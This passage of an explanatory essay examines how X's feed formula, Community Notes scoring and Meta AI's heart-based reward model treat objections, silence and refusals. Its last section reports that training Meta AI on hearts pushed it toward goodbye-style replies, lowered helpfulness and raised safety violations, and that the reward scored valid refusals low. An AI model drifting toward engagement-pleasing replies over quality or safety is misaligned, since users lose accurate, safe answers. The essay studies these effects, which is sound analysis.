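Another approach uses skips as input rather than as part of the reward. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) includes skips alongside positive responses in the user's history and labels each as one or the other. It does not adopt earlier methods built around explicit dislikes, because dislikes are scarce and differ in kind from the hundreds of ambiguous skips in each user's history. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that using dislikes only as input may not be enough, since they had little effect on live recommendations until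 the model trained on them.

Platforms can also ask for feedback from users who would otherwise have given none. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of a short-video platform's main traffic, more users reported being satisfied, fewer reported being dissatisfied, and watch time rose.

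Even when a user clearly objects to a video, the reason may be unclear. Chen and colleagues give the example of a woman who enjoyed videos about food and animals but was upset by one of people barbecuing rabbits. Hiding all food videos from her would be a mistake. The researchers collected about 1,000 objections with users' explanations and sorted the reasons into negative or offensive content, boring content and disturbing images. They then trained a model to predict both the objection and its reason, and quick skips fell by 9.4% when they deployed it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, argue for using written comments in the same way, since someone who complains about jump scares may still want psychological horror. They say existing commercial systems often ignore such complaints.

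YouTube has tried to make its feedback buttons more specific. In December 2025 it tested merging "Dislike" and "Not interested" into a single option on Shorts, its short-video service, with some users seeing one label and some the other (Tubefilter, *YouTube hid the dislike button. Now it's considering a name change*, 2025). In June 2026 it began removing the dislike button from Shorts, saying that a dislike could mean anything from poor audio to a matter of taste (Tubefilter, 2026). Viewers can now choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend this channel", or report a video that may break the rules. Someone who likes the topic and the channel but thinks a particular video is bad no longer has a button for that, and will probably give no feedback.

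## Likes and reports in X's ranking formula

People on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, can object to a post by marking it "not interested", reporting it, or muting or blocking its author. The software that ranks X's main feed, "For You", predicts each of these reactions separately, as it does likes and replies, and combines all the predictions into one number only at the end. Until then, X can distinguish a post that would bore someone from one they would report.

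### How X scores a post

X publishes code for its feed in xAI's public repository, *x-algorithm*. On 13 August 2026 it added the numbers it uses to rank posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, describes them in detail.

When someone opens the feed, the system gathers recent posts from accounts they follow and posts by strangers that might interest them. A model called Phoenix then estimates the probability that the viewer will react to each post in each of dozens of ways. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Phoenix evaluates each post separately, so the other candidates don't affect that post's score.

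The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 5 × P(reply) + … − 43.2 × P("not interested") − 58.8 × P(mute) − 31.2 × P(block) − 234 × P(report)

The dots stand for the other reactions, such as reposting (weight 1), following the author (4) and copying the link to share it elsewhere (20). After some adjustments, the 50 highest-scoring posts go through final checks, and 35 reach the feed, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code.

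The formula has no term for a viewer's silence, but it does count viewing time. Each second that Phoenix expects the viewer to spend on a post adds 0.004 to the post's score. Ten expected seconds of silent reading therefore add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like, even if the viewer is appalled by the post.

The weights have changed since X first published them in 2023. The 2023 figures come from a guide by the software company PostEverywhere, which took them from X's documentation. The December 2026 figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, who reads each release of the code with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

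| Predicted reaction | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (shared with mute and block) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −74 (shared) | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74 (shared) | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |
| Report weight divided by like weight | 738 | 468 | 331 |

The 2023 formula merged three kinds of objection into a single "negative feedback" prediction, but the current formula separates them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* praised the 2023 formula's high weight on negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds by telling the system what they didn't want, though it said more explicit controls would have been better.

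Because the weights are outside the model, X can change them without retraining it. Mick counted four increases in the "not interested" penalty between August and December. But the weight of a like rose proportionally more, so the penalty is now 79 times the weight of a like, down from 86 times in August.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Each weight in X's formula multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. The formula never counts the likes or reports a post already has, so a post does not lose 234 points when someone reports it. After the August release, many people divided 234 (for a report) by 0.5 (for a like) and concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct them.

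A report still has an indirect effect. According to Antipov, it mainly changes what X recommends to people who behave like the person who made it, and it counts towards ranking only if that person came across the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have much less influence on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that organised reporting could still affect moderation or other systems outside the formula.

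The report weight is so large because reports are rare. According to X's note, a report is on average more than 1,000 times less likely than a like. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a typical post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it. The chance of a like adds 0.01 to the post's score. The chance of a report subtracts 0.0047, less than half as much, even though the report weight is 468 times as large. If both weights were 0.5, the chance of a report would subtract 0.00001 and would almost never change the order of the feed.

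With a ratio of 468, if the chance of a report rises by a tenth of a percentage point, the chance of a like has to rise by 46.8 points to offset it. X's correction is right that likes and reports don't cancel one for one as they arrive, but the formula still lets expected approval offset expected objections.

Scaling weights by rarity also makes them hard to interpret, because each published number combines how rare a reaction is with how much X cares about it. Blocking someone is a more drastic step than marking a post "not interested", yet it has the smallest penalty of the four, as Social Media Today noticed. X may regard a block as a judgement on the author more than on the post, or blocks may be more common on X than mutes. Likewise, a report has 7.5 times the weight of a block, but this doesn't mean that X considers it 7.5 times as serious.

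### Posts with a negative total

If the expected objections outweigh the expected approvals, the total is negative. X keeps the post but rescales its score into a narrow band just above zero, which ranks it below every post whose total was zero or more. Posts within the band stay in their original order.

This makes the later adjustments work properly. For example, X multiplies the scores of posts by strangers by 0.75 to favour accounts the viewer follows. That lowers a small positive score, but it would raise a score of −2 to −1.5 and move the post up the ranking.

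The band also separates a lack of response from an objection. If Phoenix predicts that the viewer will ignore a post completely, the post scores zero and ranks above every post with a negative total. Recommenders that count a lack of response as a negative label lose this distinction.

However, scores within the band barely reflect how strong the objections are. Take a post with a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.09% chance of a report. Its total is −0.01. If the chance of a report were 1%, the total would be −2.14, but the post would end up in the same narrow band. This makes little difference while the system has thousands of better candidates, since neither version is likely to reach the feed. It would matter more if a system used the scores for training, because a post that one viewer in a hundred would report would score almost the same as one just below zero.

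### Two posts with the same score

Posts with positive totals can hide objections too. The two posts below are invented, and every reaction not listed has a probability of zero.

| | Quiet post | Divisive post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 2.56%, adding 0.0128 | 20%, adding 0.1 |
| Chance of a reply | 0 | 2%, adding 0.1 |
| Chance of a report | 0 | 0.08%, subtracting 0.1872 |
| Score | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |

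The formula ranks the quiet post and the divisive post equally. If X showed each to 10,000 viewers with these probabilities, the quiet post would receive 256 likes and no reports, while the divisive post would receive 2,000 likes, 200 replies and eight reports.

Those eight people might have disagreed with a political opinion or recognised a scam. The formula has one term for reports of every kind, so P(report) and the score would be the same in both cases.

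A small prediction error would also break the tie. If Phoenix predicted a 0.04% chance of a report when the true chance was 0.08%, the divisive post would score 0.1064, more than eight times as much as the quiet one. This error would be hard to notice, since it amounts to four reports in 10,000 views.

Changes to other weights can have a similar effect. If the like weight is 0.708, as in December, and the reply weight is still 5, the quiet post scores 0.018 and the divisive one 0.054. The divisive post then ranks well ahead, even though the report weight and the probability of a report are unchanged. X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the author follow each other. Under the August weights, that change alone would raise the divisive post's score to 0.3128, 24 times that of the quiet one.

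Replies are a further problem because people often use them to object. The formula adds 5 × P(reply) whether the reply is friendly or hostile, so it counts some objections as approval. If all the expected replies to the divisive post were complaints and X gave them no weight, the post's total would fall to −0.087.

Some evidence suggests that X's feed rewards anger. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) describes a *PNAS* study that found the feed put engagement above everything else. The study also found that the feed showed more ragebait (posts that provoke anger) to people who said they were Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear. Such posts would do well under the formula if they drew many angry replies and few reports.

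In November 2026, X began to address one version of this problem by adding labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies to a post with that label don't count towards the post's ranking. Mick thinks the rule is probably active but couldn't confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. The label targets posts that push people to reply, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to one that makes people angry without asking for a response.

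### A separate limit on predicted reports

X could break the tie by removing any post whose predicted chance of a report exceeds a fixed limit, such as 0.05%, whatever its other probabilities. This would remove the divisive post and keep the quiet one. Changing the weight of a like would not affect the limit. Safe RLHF, a method for training chatbots, constrains harm similarly.

Late merging makes the limit easy to apply because Phoenix already predicts P(report) separately. A model trained only on a net score would have no separate P(report) to limit.

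But a limit on predicted reports would do little to protect viewers who never report anything, since their P(report) would stay low even for a post that upset them badly.

It would do even less for people outside the audience. Suppose a post mocks a private individual, and X shows it mostly to people who enjoy that sort of thing. Each viewer's P(report) could be close to zero, although the person it mocks would report it at once. X could instead average P(report) over a wide range of users, including many who would never normally see the post. That would catch more such cases, but it would also let a large group keep a post from everyone by reporting similar posts, which the current per-viewer design makes harder.

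X does have limits that likes can't offset, but they don't use P(report). A separate visibility system checks posts for labels such as spam, malicious links, hate speech and violent speech. It can allow a post, put it behind a warning or remove it from the feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that posts go through 26 more checks when the viewer doesn't follow the author. One of the extra checks is a spam detector that X has set to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms.

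These rules should stop many seriously harmful posts before the formula's trade-offs matter. The equal scores are a greater concern for posts that upset people but don't receive a label, because X has little besides the predicted objections to judge them by.

### What the published code leaves out

Nobody outside X knows how often the feed contains anything like the divisive post, because the company has never published enough to calculate the probabilities for real posts. Researchers have made similar complaints about every major release. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described the 2023 code as "highly redacted" and incomplete. X published a new version in January 2026, which Elon Musk presented as a victory for transparency. Researchers told Engadget that it still wasn't the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works (*X's 'open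 source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that the newer code reveals less than the old code in one respect. Earlier versions openly gave Musk's posts special treatment and included measurements comparing Republican and Democratic posts. Any such preferences in the newer system would be inside the trained model, where nobody can find them by reading the code. The model has learned that posts that attract a lot of attention are likely to interest other people, and the institute says populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of that attention.

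X addressed some of these criticisms in its August release, which included the ranking weights, the code that trains Phoenix, and artificial data for running a small version of the model. But *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the release, lists several important omissions: the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the method for compiling each viewer's history, and the instructions X gives to the AI system that labels posts. X also substituted the placeholder 9.99 for several of the cutoffs that set how severe a post must be before a rule applies.

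Outsiders can therefore check how X turns probabilities into a score, including that it multiplies P(report) by −234, but they can't check the probabilities themselves. They can't tell whether Phoenix predicts reports accurately, or equally well for scams, threats and unpopular opinions, and they can't test what a limit of 0.05% would remove.

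## Downvotes, ignored comments and undecided fact-checking notes

X's ranking formula predicts objections separately from approvals but then lets approvals offset them. Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, keeps the two separate in its results as well. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithm then gives the note one of three statuses. If people who usually disagree with each other both rate a note well, it becomes *Helpful* and appears publicly under the post. If they agree that it is poor, it becomes *Not Helpful*. Otherwise it stays at *Needs More Ratings*.

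"Undecided" would be a better name for that last status, because a note can have dozens of ratings and still not leave it.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts each rating with a formula that Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

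Here μ is how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The product f_u × f_n, the rater's viewpoint times the note's slant, raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's *intercept*. It measures how well people rate the note after the formula accounts for their generosity and viewpoint, and it is the note's helpfulness score.

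The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from who agrees with whom across many notes, without being given anyone's politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative viewpoint values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

The algorithm searches for the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for values far from zero. In the version that Chuai and colleagues reproduced, the penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint or slant. Therefore, when an intercept and a slant would explain the ratings equally well, the algorithm attributes most of the effect to slant.

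Suppose every rater has a viewpoint of −1 (left) or +1 (right), and μ + i_u = 0.5 for every rater. With many ratings, four invented notes would score as follows.

| Note | Left raters | Right raters | Slant | Intercept | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All say "helpful" | All say "helpful" | 0 | 0.5 | Helpful |
| B | All say "helpful" | All say "not helpful" | −0.5 | 0 | Needs More Ratings |
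| C | All say "helpful" | No ratings | −0.42 | 0.08 | Needs More Ratings |
| D | All say "not helpful" | All say "not helpful" | 0 | −0.5 | Not Helpful |

Note B would still have an intercept of zero if 80 of its 100 raters were on the left, even though its approval would then be 80%. Note C has no objections, but its ratings fit a slant of −0.5 just as well as an intercept of 0.5. The total penalty is smallest when five sixths of the effect is assigned to slant. Notes that the right objects to and notes that the right doesn't rate therefore get the same status and nearly the same score.

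Notes with few ratings also tend to score close to zero. The penalty is the same size however many people rate the note, while each extra rating adds evidence that can outweigh it. Li and Bakker point out that this lowers the scores of notes that have simply had less attention.

To become Helpful, a note needs an intercept above a set threshold, which in effect takes at least ten ratings. A note that falls short isn't automatically rejected, because rejection has its own thresholds. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) added to the programme's public documentation one rule under which rejection, like approval, requires agreement across viewpoints. The note must have at least three raters on each side of the viewpoint scale. Its average rating must be 0.4 or lower on each side, and the average of those two figures must be 0.3 or lower. Note D meets these conditions. Note B doesn't,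 because the left likes it, and neither does note C, because it has no raters on the right.

### Why most notes stay undecided

X began letting AI systems write Community Notes in September 2025, but only people can rate them. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the US think tank R Street Institute, counted the statuses of 423,915 notes from that month to March 2026.

| Status | Human-written notes | AI-written notes | All notes |
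|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 8.9% | 18.0% | 9.6% |
| Not Helpful | 4.1% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Needs More Ratings | 79.5% | 71.5% | 78.9% |
| No status yet | 7.4% | 8.2% | 7.5% |

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher undecided share, 87.7%, in the programme's first four years. The post that drew the most notes in that period was Donald Trump's mugshot with the words "Election Interference". None of the 90 notes volunteers wrote on it reached Helpful status.

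Lack of attention explains only some of these cases. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings in June 2026. The other 46% had enough ratings to become Helpful but hadn't won broad agreement. Purnell applied a different test to a different set of notes, all written by AI, and found an even larger role for disagreement. Only 7,040 of the 22,499 undecided notes in that set simply lacked ratings. The rest carried a flag that Purnell interprets as a sign of support from only one political side.

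How a researcher counts undecided notes can change which writers look better. Li and Bakker built an AI writer that published 1,614 notes over three months and compared its notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. The second and third rows below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Measure | AI writer | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful notes as a share of all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
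| Helpful minus Not Helpful, as a share of all notes | 12.0% | 13.9% |
| Helpful notes as a share of decided notes | 92% | 81% |

Human writers are ahead if undecided notes count as failures or zeros, and the AI writer is ahead if they are left out. This is partly because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most of the human notes came first and collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22 for the AI notes). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Leaving out the undecided notes therefore gave the fairer comparison in this case.

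Leaving out undecided notes can also mislead. Purnell estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes short of ratings would become Helpful if enough people rated them, because 89% of decided AI notes were rated Helpful. This assumes that the notes people ignored are as good as the ones they rated. But contributors can choose not to rate notes they don't find helpful, as Miller and colleagues point out, so some missing ratings probably reflect mild disapproval.

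Raters who mark a note "not helpful" don't necessarily think it is false. They can give several reasons for the rating. Among "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, 51% included the reason that the post didn't need a note, and 32% included the reason that the note was incorrect. One rejected note correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

### Training AI writers on community ratings

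Researchers from several universities and X's Community Notes team have proposed using these ratings to train the AI writers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) calls the method *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft note. The system would calculate the note's expected intercept from those predictions and use it as the reward for training the writer.

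This reward would separate rejected notes from undecided ones only by degree. In the example above, a writer would earn −0.5 for note D and 0 for note B. Because rejection has no separate signal, a writer that produced one note like A and one like D would earn the same total as one that produced two notes like B.

The proposal addresses one cause of undecided notes. The reward model would predict ratings from every kind of rater, so a draft shouldn't lose reward merely because few people had seen similar notes. Li and colleagues worry more that a writer trained to score highly might produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding novelty, but did not test any version of the method.

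X has since trained a customised version of its Grok model on Community Notes data. The model, which X's Community Writer uses, learned from "what people previously found helpful". Miller and colleagues don't disclose the reward, so outsiders can't tell how the training treated rejected and undecided notes. They do describe the software around the model, which treats the two kinds of note differently at different stages.

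| Part of the system | Purpose | Treatment of rejected and undecided notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Chooses posts that are likely to get a Helpful note | Merges them as "no Helpful note" |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Filters drafts by their chance of becoming Helpful | Merges them as "not Helpful" |
| Recent Context Rejector | Compares a draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures | Counts rejected and deleted notes as failures and leaves out other undecided notes |
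| Deletion Model | Withdraws notes that are unlikely to become Helpful | Withdraws both |
| Writing quota | Limits how many notes an AI writer can submit | Counts a rejected note as −1 and an undecided note as 0 |

The Deletion Model can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings. It receives separate counts of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" ratings from three viewpoint groups, but uses them only to estimate whether the note will succeed. Combining these counts into one estimate does little harm here, because the model is used only to decide whether volunteers should spend more time on the note. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52% of all Helpful notes while using only 22% of the ratings.

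The quota has to judge writers, and X gives rejections more weight there. It applies to every AI writer and depends mainly on a *hit rate*:

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + undecided)

Suppose two writers' last 100 notes all have at least ten ratings. One writer has 10 Helpful notes and no rejections, and the other has 25 Helpful notes and 15 rejections. Both have a hit rate of 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. But X also caps the rejection rate at 10% for writers who want more than the smallest selection of posts, and the second writer exceeds that cap. Any writer with three rejections among its last five decided notes also drops to five notes a day or fewer. Helpful notes elsewhere in a writer's record don't exempt it from either limit.

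X also treats undecided notes differently depending on how many ratings they have. One version of the hit rate, covering the last 14 days, leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't lose quota for correcting posts that few people see. Undecided notes with ten or more ratings still lower the hit rate. Miller and colleagues did not test the system without these rules, so the rules' effect on the quality of notes is unknown.

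### What downvotes and silence do to authors

People who write online also respond to ratings, and they appear to respond differently to objections than to silence. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied comments on four websites: CNN, the political news site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. The data cover March 2012 to August 2013 and include 42 million comments, 140 million votes and 1.8 million users. About half of the comments received no votes.

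The researchers first needed a way to combine upvotes and downvotes, so they asked 66 online workers how they would feel about various vote counts. The share of votes that were upvotes explained 92% of the variation in the answers, compared with 88% for upvotes minus downvotes and 41% for upvotes alone. The share is undefined for a comment without votes, so ignored comments are not treated as badly received ones.

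A comment counted as badly received if it had at least ten votes and its share of upvotes was in the bottom quarter for that site. This is a low bar for calling something downvoted. On Breitbart, where people rarely downvoted, a comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote would have qualified. On CNN, seven upvotes and three downvotes would have been enough.

People who write badly received comments may simply be worse writers, so Cheng and colleagues compared similar people. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its text alone and used the prediction as a measure of quality. They paired writers whose comments had almost identical predicted quality but very different votes. The paired writers had also posted a similar number of comments before, with a similar share of upvotes, and their comments were similar in length. On CNN this produced 35,640 pairs. The researchers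 compared each writer's next three comments with the one that had received the votes.

The quality of authors' comments fell slightly after a bad reception and didn't change consistently after a good one. The measure of quality was rough, and explained only a quarter of the variation in people's judgements of 171 comments. Readers also became harsher towards authors who had done badly. On CNN, the share of upvotes on those authors' later comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points lower than predicted from the text alone.

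The researchers matched authors who had been posting equally often. Those whose posts were received badly then posted about 30% more often than before, and those whose posts were received well posted about 20% more often. Authors who received no votes posted about 15% less often. A site that merged downvotes with silence would combine the group whose posting increased most with the only group that posted less.

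The comparison with ignored authors is weaker than the comparison between the matched pairs, which included only authors whose comments received votes. People whose comments received no votes may already have been losing interest, or may have commented on articles that few people still read. Cheng and colleagues still suggest that a community might do better to ignore bad behaviour than to punish it.

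Objections that include an explanation may affect people differently from downvotes, which give none. Mohammadi and colleagues describe research in which people whose posts received Community Notes later posted less often, and their later posts showed more signs of careful thought. The explanation in a note might account for this, but public correction also differs from a downvote in other ways, including the embarrassment it can cause.

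### Coordinated objections

Objections are poor evidence about a text if people coordinate them to suppress it. *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes*, an article by Columbia University's Tow Center in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note became Helpful about three hours after its author proposed it. An account called Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it "not helpful". About a day later, the note had returned to Needs More Ratings and no longer appeared on the post. The Tow Center found at least 20 other similar requests from Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

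The order of events doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the result is what one would expect from the scoring model. Objections from one side can pull a note below the approval threshold without meeting the conditions for rejection. That is enough for a campaign against a note to succeed, because X hides undecided notes from the public as well as rejected ones. Meta uses a similar system. According to its *Community Notes* page, a note stays unpublished if raters can't agree or if they agree that it isn't helpful.

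Notes often lose their status without any known campaign. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared. Once a note was public, its ratings rose among people with views similar to its author's and fell among people with opposing views. The researchers' simulations suggest that the opponents' ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances, though some of those opponents may have found real faults in the notes.

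X has tried to make the ratings harder to manipulate. It gives more weight to raters who are good at identifying notes that people with different viewpoints will find helpful (Community Notes, *Contributor Scores*). In March 2025 it also began delaying every successful note for a minimum period to collect more ratings, with a longer delay for notes that seemed likely to lose their status (Community Notes, 2025). The 30.2% figure predates this change, so the rate may be lower now.

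Waiting would further delay notes, which already took an average of 26 hours to appear in the programme's first four years, by which time many posts are past their peak. Weighting raters may not be enough either, since Mohammadi and colleagues cite simulations in which a small fraction of biased or careless raters kept helpful notes from ever appearing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has concluded that Meta's protections against people manipulating its notes still need checking against data from real use.

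### Reports from users and the harms they miss

Outsiders can study coordinated ratings because X publishes them. Ordinary reports of harmful posts are private, which makes false reports much harder to count. The nearest public equivalent is X's "Request a Community Note" button, which lets any user flag a post as misleading.

Chuai and colleagues cite research showing that people who request notes disproportionately target posts by Democrats, while the volunteers who write notes more often choose posts by Republicans. But political motives don't necessarily make a flag wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as other people did, with no notable drop in accuracy.

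X responds by weighting each request by how the person's earlier requests turned out. Someone who repeatedly flags posts that never receive a Helpful note gradually loses influence. This deals with unreliable individuals better than simply counting requests. However, a new account has no record to judge, and someone who is right about a divisive subject may get a poor record because the notes stay undecided.

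Weighting complaints can't make up for missing ones. X sorts flagged posts into feeds for AI writers according to how strongly users have signalled a problem. Miller and colleagues measured what share of posts with a Helpful human-written note appeared in each feed. The smallest feed, which requires several requests, contained 24% of them. A larger feed, which requires one request, contained 70%. The largest, which also accepts indirect signals such as a user asking Grok whether a post is true, contained 73%.

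More than a quarter of the posts that volunteers successfully corrected therefore never appeared in any of the feeds. Some may have drawn requests that counted for little because of the requesters' records, but many probably drew none. These are the easier cases, since at least one volunteer noticed each post and knew enough to write a correction. A post that misled everyone who saw it would draw neither a request nor a note, so it would not be included in the count.

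## Meta's chatbot reward based on heart reactions

Community Notes counts an objection differently from a missing rating. When Meta trained its assistant, Meta AI, on reactions from ordinary users, it counted only a heart as approval and gave every reply without one the same negative label. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how this affected the chatbot.

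Meta AI's users can press and hold a reply to react with a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of replies, often when the chatbot has acted as a companion, recommended something or helped with personal writing. Users give many of these hearts at the end of a conversation, as a friendly way to close it.

### From hearts to a reward model

The researchers assembled one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. At the natural rate, about 1,000 of the million replies would have had a heart, and a model could have been right 99.9% of the time by predicting 0 every time. The researchers therefore raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, or 100,000 examples.

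They then trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to estimate the probability p that a reply would get a heart. They called this reward model P[Love]. Its loss was binary cross-entropy:

loss = −log p, if the reply got a heart

loss = −log(1 − p), if it did not

Google's short-video recommender used the second formula for videos with a negative response, such as a dislike, while Meta used it for every reply without a heart. A heart raises the reply's score by 1 − p, and the absence of one lowers it by p. Meta's method therefore treats a reply that got a thumbs-down the same as one that got no reaction.

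Raising the share of hearts changes the scale of the scores but not their order. It multiplies the odds of a heart by 111, from 1:999 to 1:9, so a reply with a 0.1% chance of a heart in real use would score about 10%, and one with a 1% chance would score about 53%.

P[Love] predicted hearts well. It ranked a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. Labelling silence as 0 is therefore reasonable for predicting hearts, but it becomes a problem when developers use the prediction to measure how good a reply is.

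### What the label 0 contains

Han and colleagues define a label of 0 as negative feedback, but they gave it to any reply without a heart. The zeros therefore include replies with a thumbs-down, replies with a thumbs-up but no heart, and replies with no reaction. The paper doesn't report how many there were of each.

Conversations with other chatbots give a rough idea of what the silent users thought. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify what people typed after 10,000 replies in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 17% of the messages expressed a negative view of the reply, 1% a positive view and 82% neither. Nam and colleagues found a similar imbalance among Google's developers, where about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. If Meta AI's users are similar, most zeros came from people who expressed no opinion, and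 a minority from people who were annoyed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a reply gets an approval only if the user likes it and does something to show it. The chance of a heart is therefore the share of users who like the reply multiplied by the share of those users who would give it a heart. The three replies below are invented.

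| Reply | Users who like it | Pleased users who give a heart | Users who give a thumbs-down | Chance of a heart | Approximate P[Love] score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm goodbye | 80% | 1% | 0% | 0.8% | 47% |
| Correct tax calculation | 95% | 0.02% | 0% | 0.019% | 2% |
| Insulting joke | 19% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.019% | 2% |

The tax calculation and the joke get the same score, although almost everyone liked the calculation and one user in twenty objected to the joke. Fewer people liked the goodbye than the calculation, but it scores far higher because people tend to give hearts to goodbyes.

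### The penalty on refusals

The most serious problem for safety was that P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Users rarely react positively when a chatbot turns them down, even if it is right to do so. When a chatbot declines a dangerous request, the missing heart is enough to label the refusal 0, even if the user doesn't object, whereas a response that helped would be labeled 1 if the user gave it a heart.

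Other research suggests that users' reactions are a poor guide to when a chatbot should refuse. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations (answers the AI made up). When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that user messages whose replies got positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average.

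Han and colleagues tried to remove the misleading examples with a simple safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias, and they left most of the data unfiltered. The filtering may have had little effect because deleting a refusal labelled 0 doesn't create a refusal labelled 1, so the model still sees few examples of refusals that deserve a high score.

Instead, they relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias. They trained the chatbot with P[Love] and two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which learned from pairwise comparisons by expert annotators. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The safety model scored replies to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, while P[Love] scored replies to prompts from real users. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one.

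A refusal could therefore score highest when the prompt came from the safety set. But if a real user's prompt called for a refusal, P[Love] would still tend to score one of the other replies higher. The safety reward could help with such prompts only if the chatbot applied what it had learned from the safety set to them. The safety reward was also one of three weighted goals, whereas Safe RLHF sets a fixed limit on harm.

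### The live test

The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on P[Love], keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
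|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety violations rose in both versions trained on hearts, so the safety reward didn't fully offset the effect of adding P[Love]. The increase was small, and tripling the weight on P[Love] didn't make it larger. The penalty on refusals may not be the cause, because adding a third reward also reduced safety's share of the total weight from 30% to 27% in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one. That reduction could have raised violations regardless of what the third reward measured.

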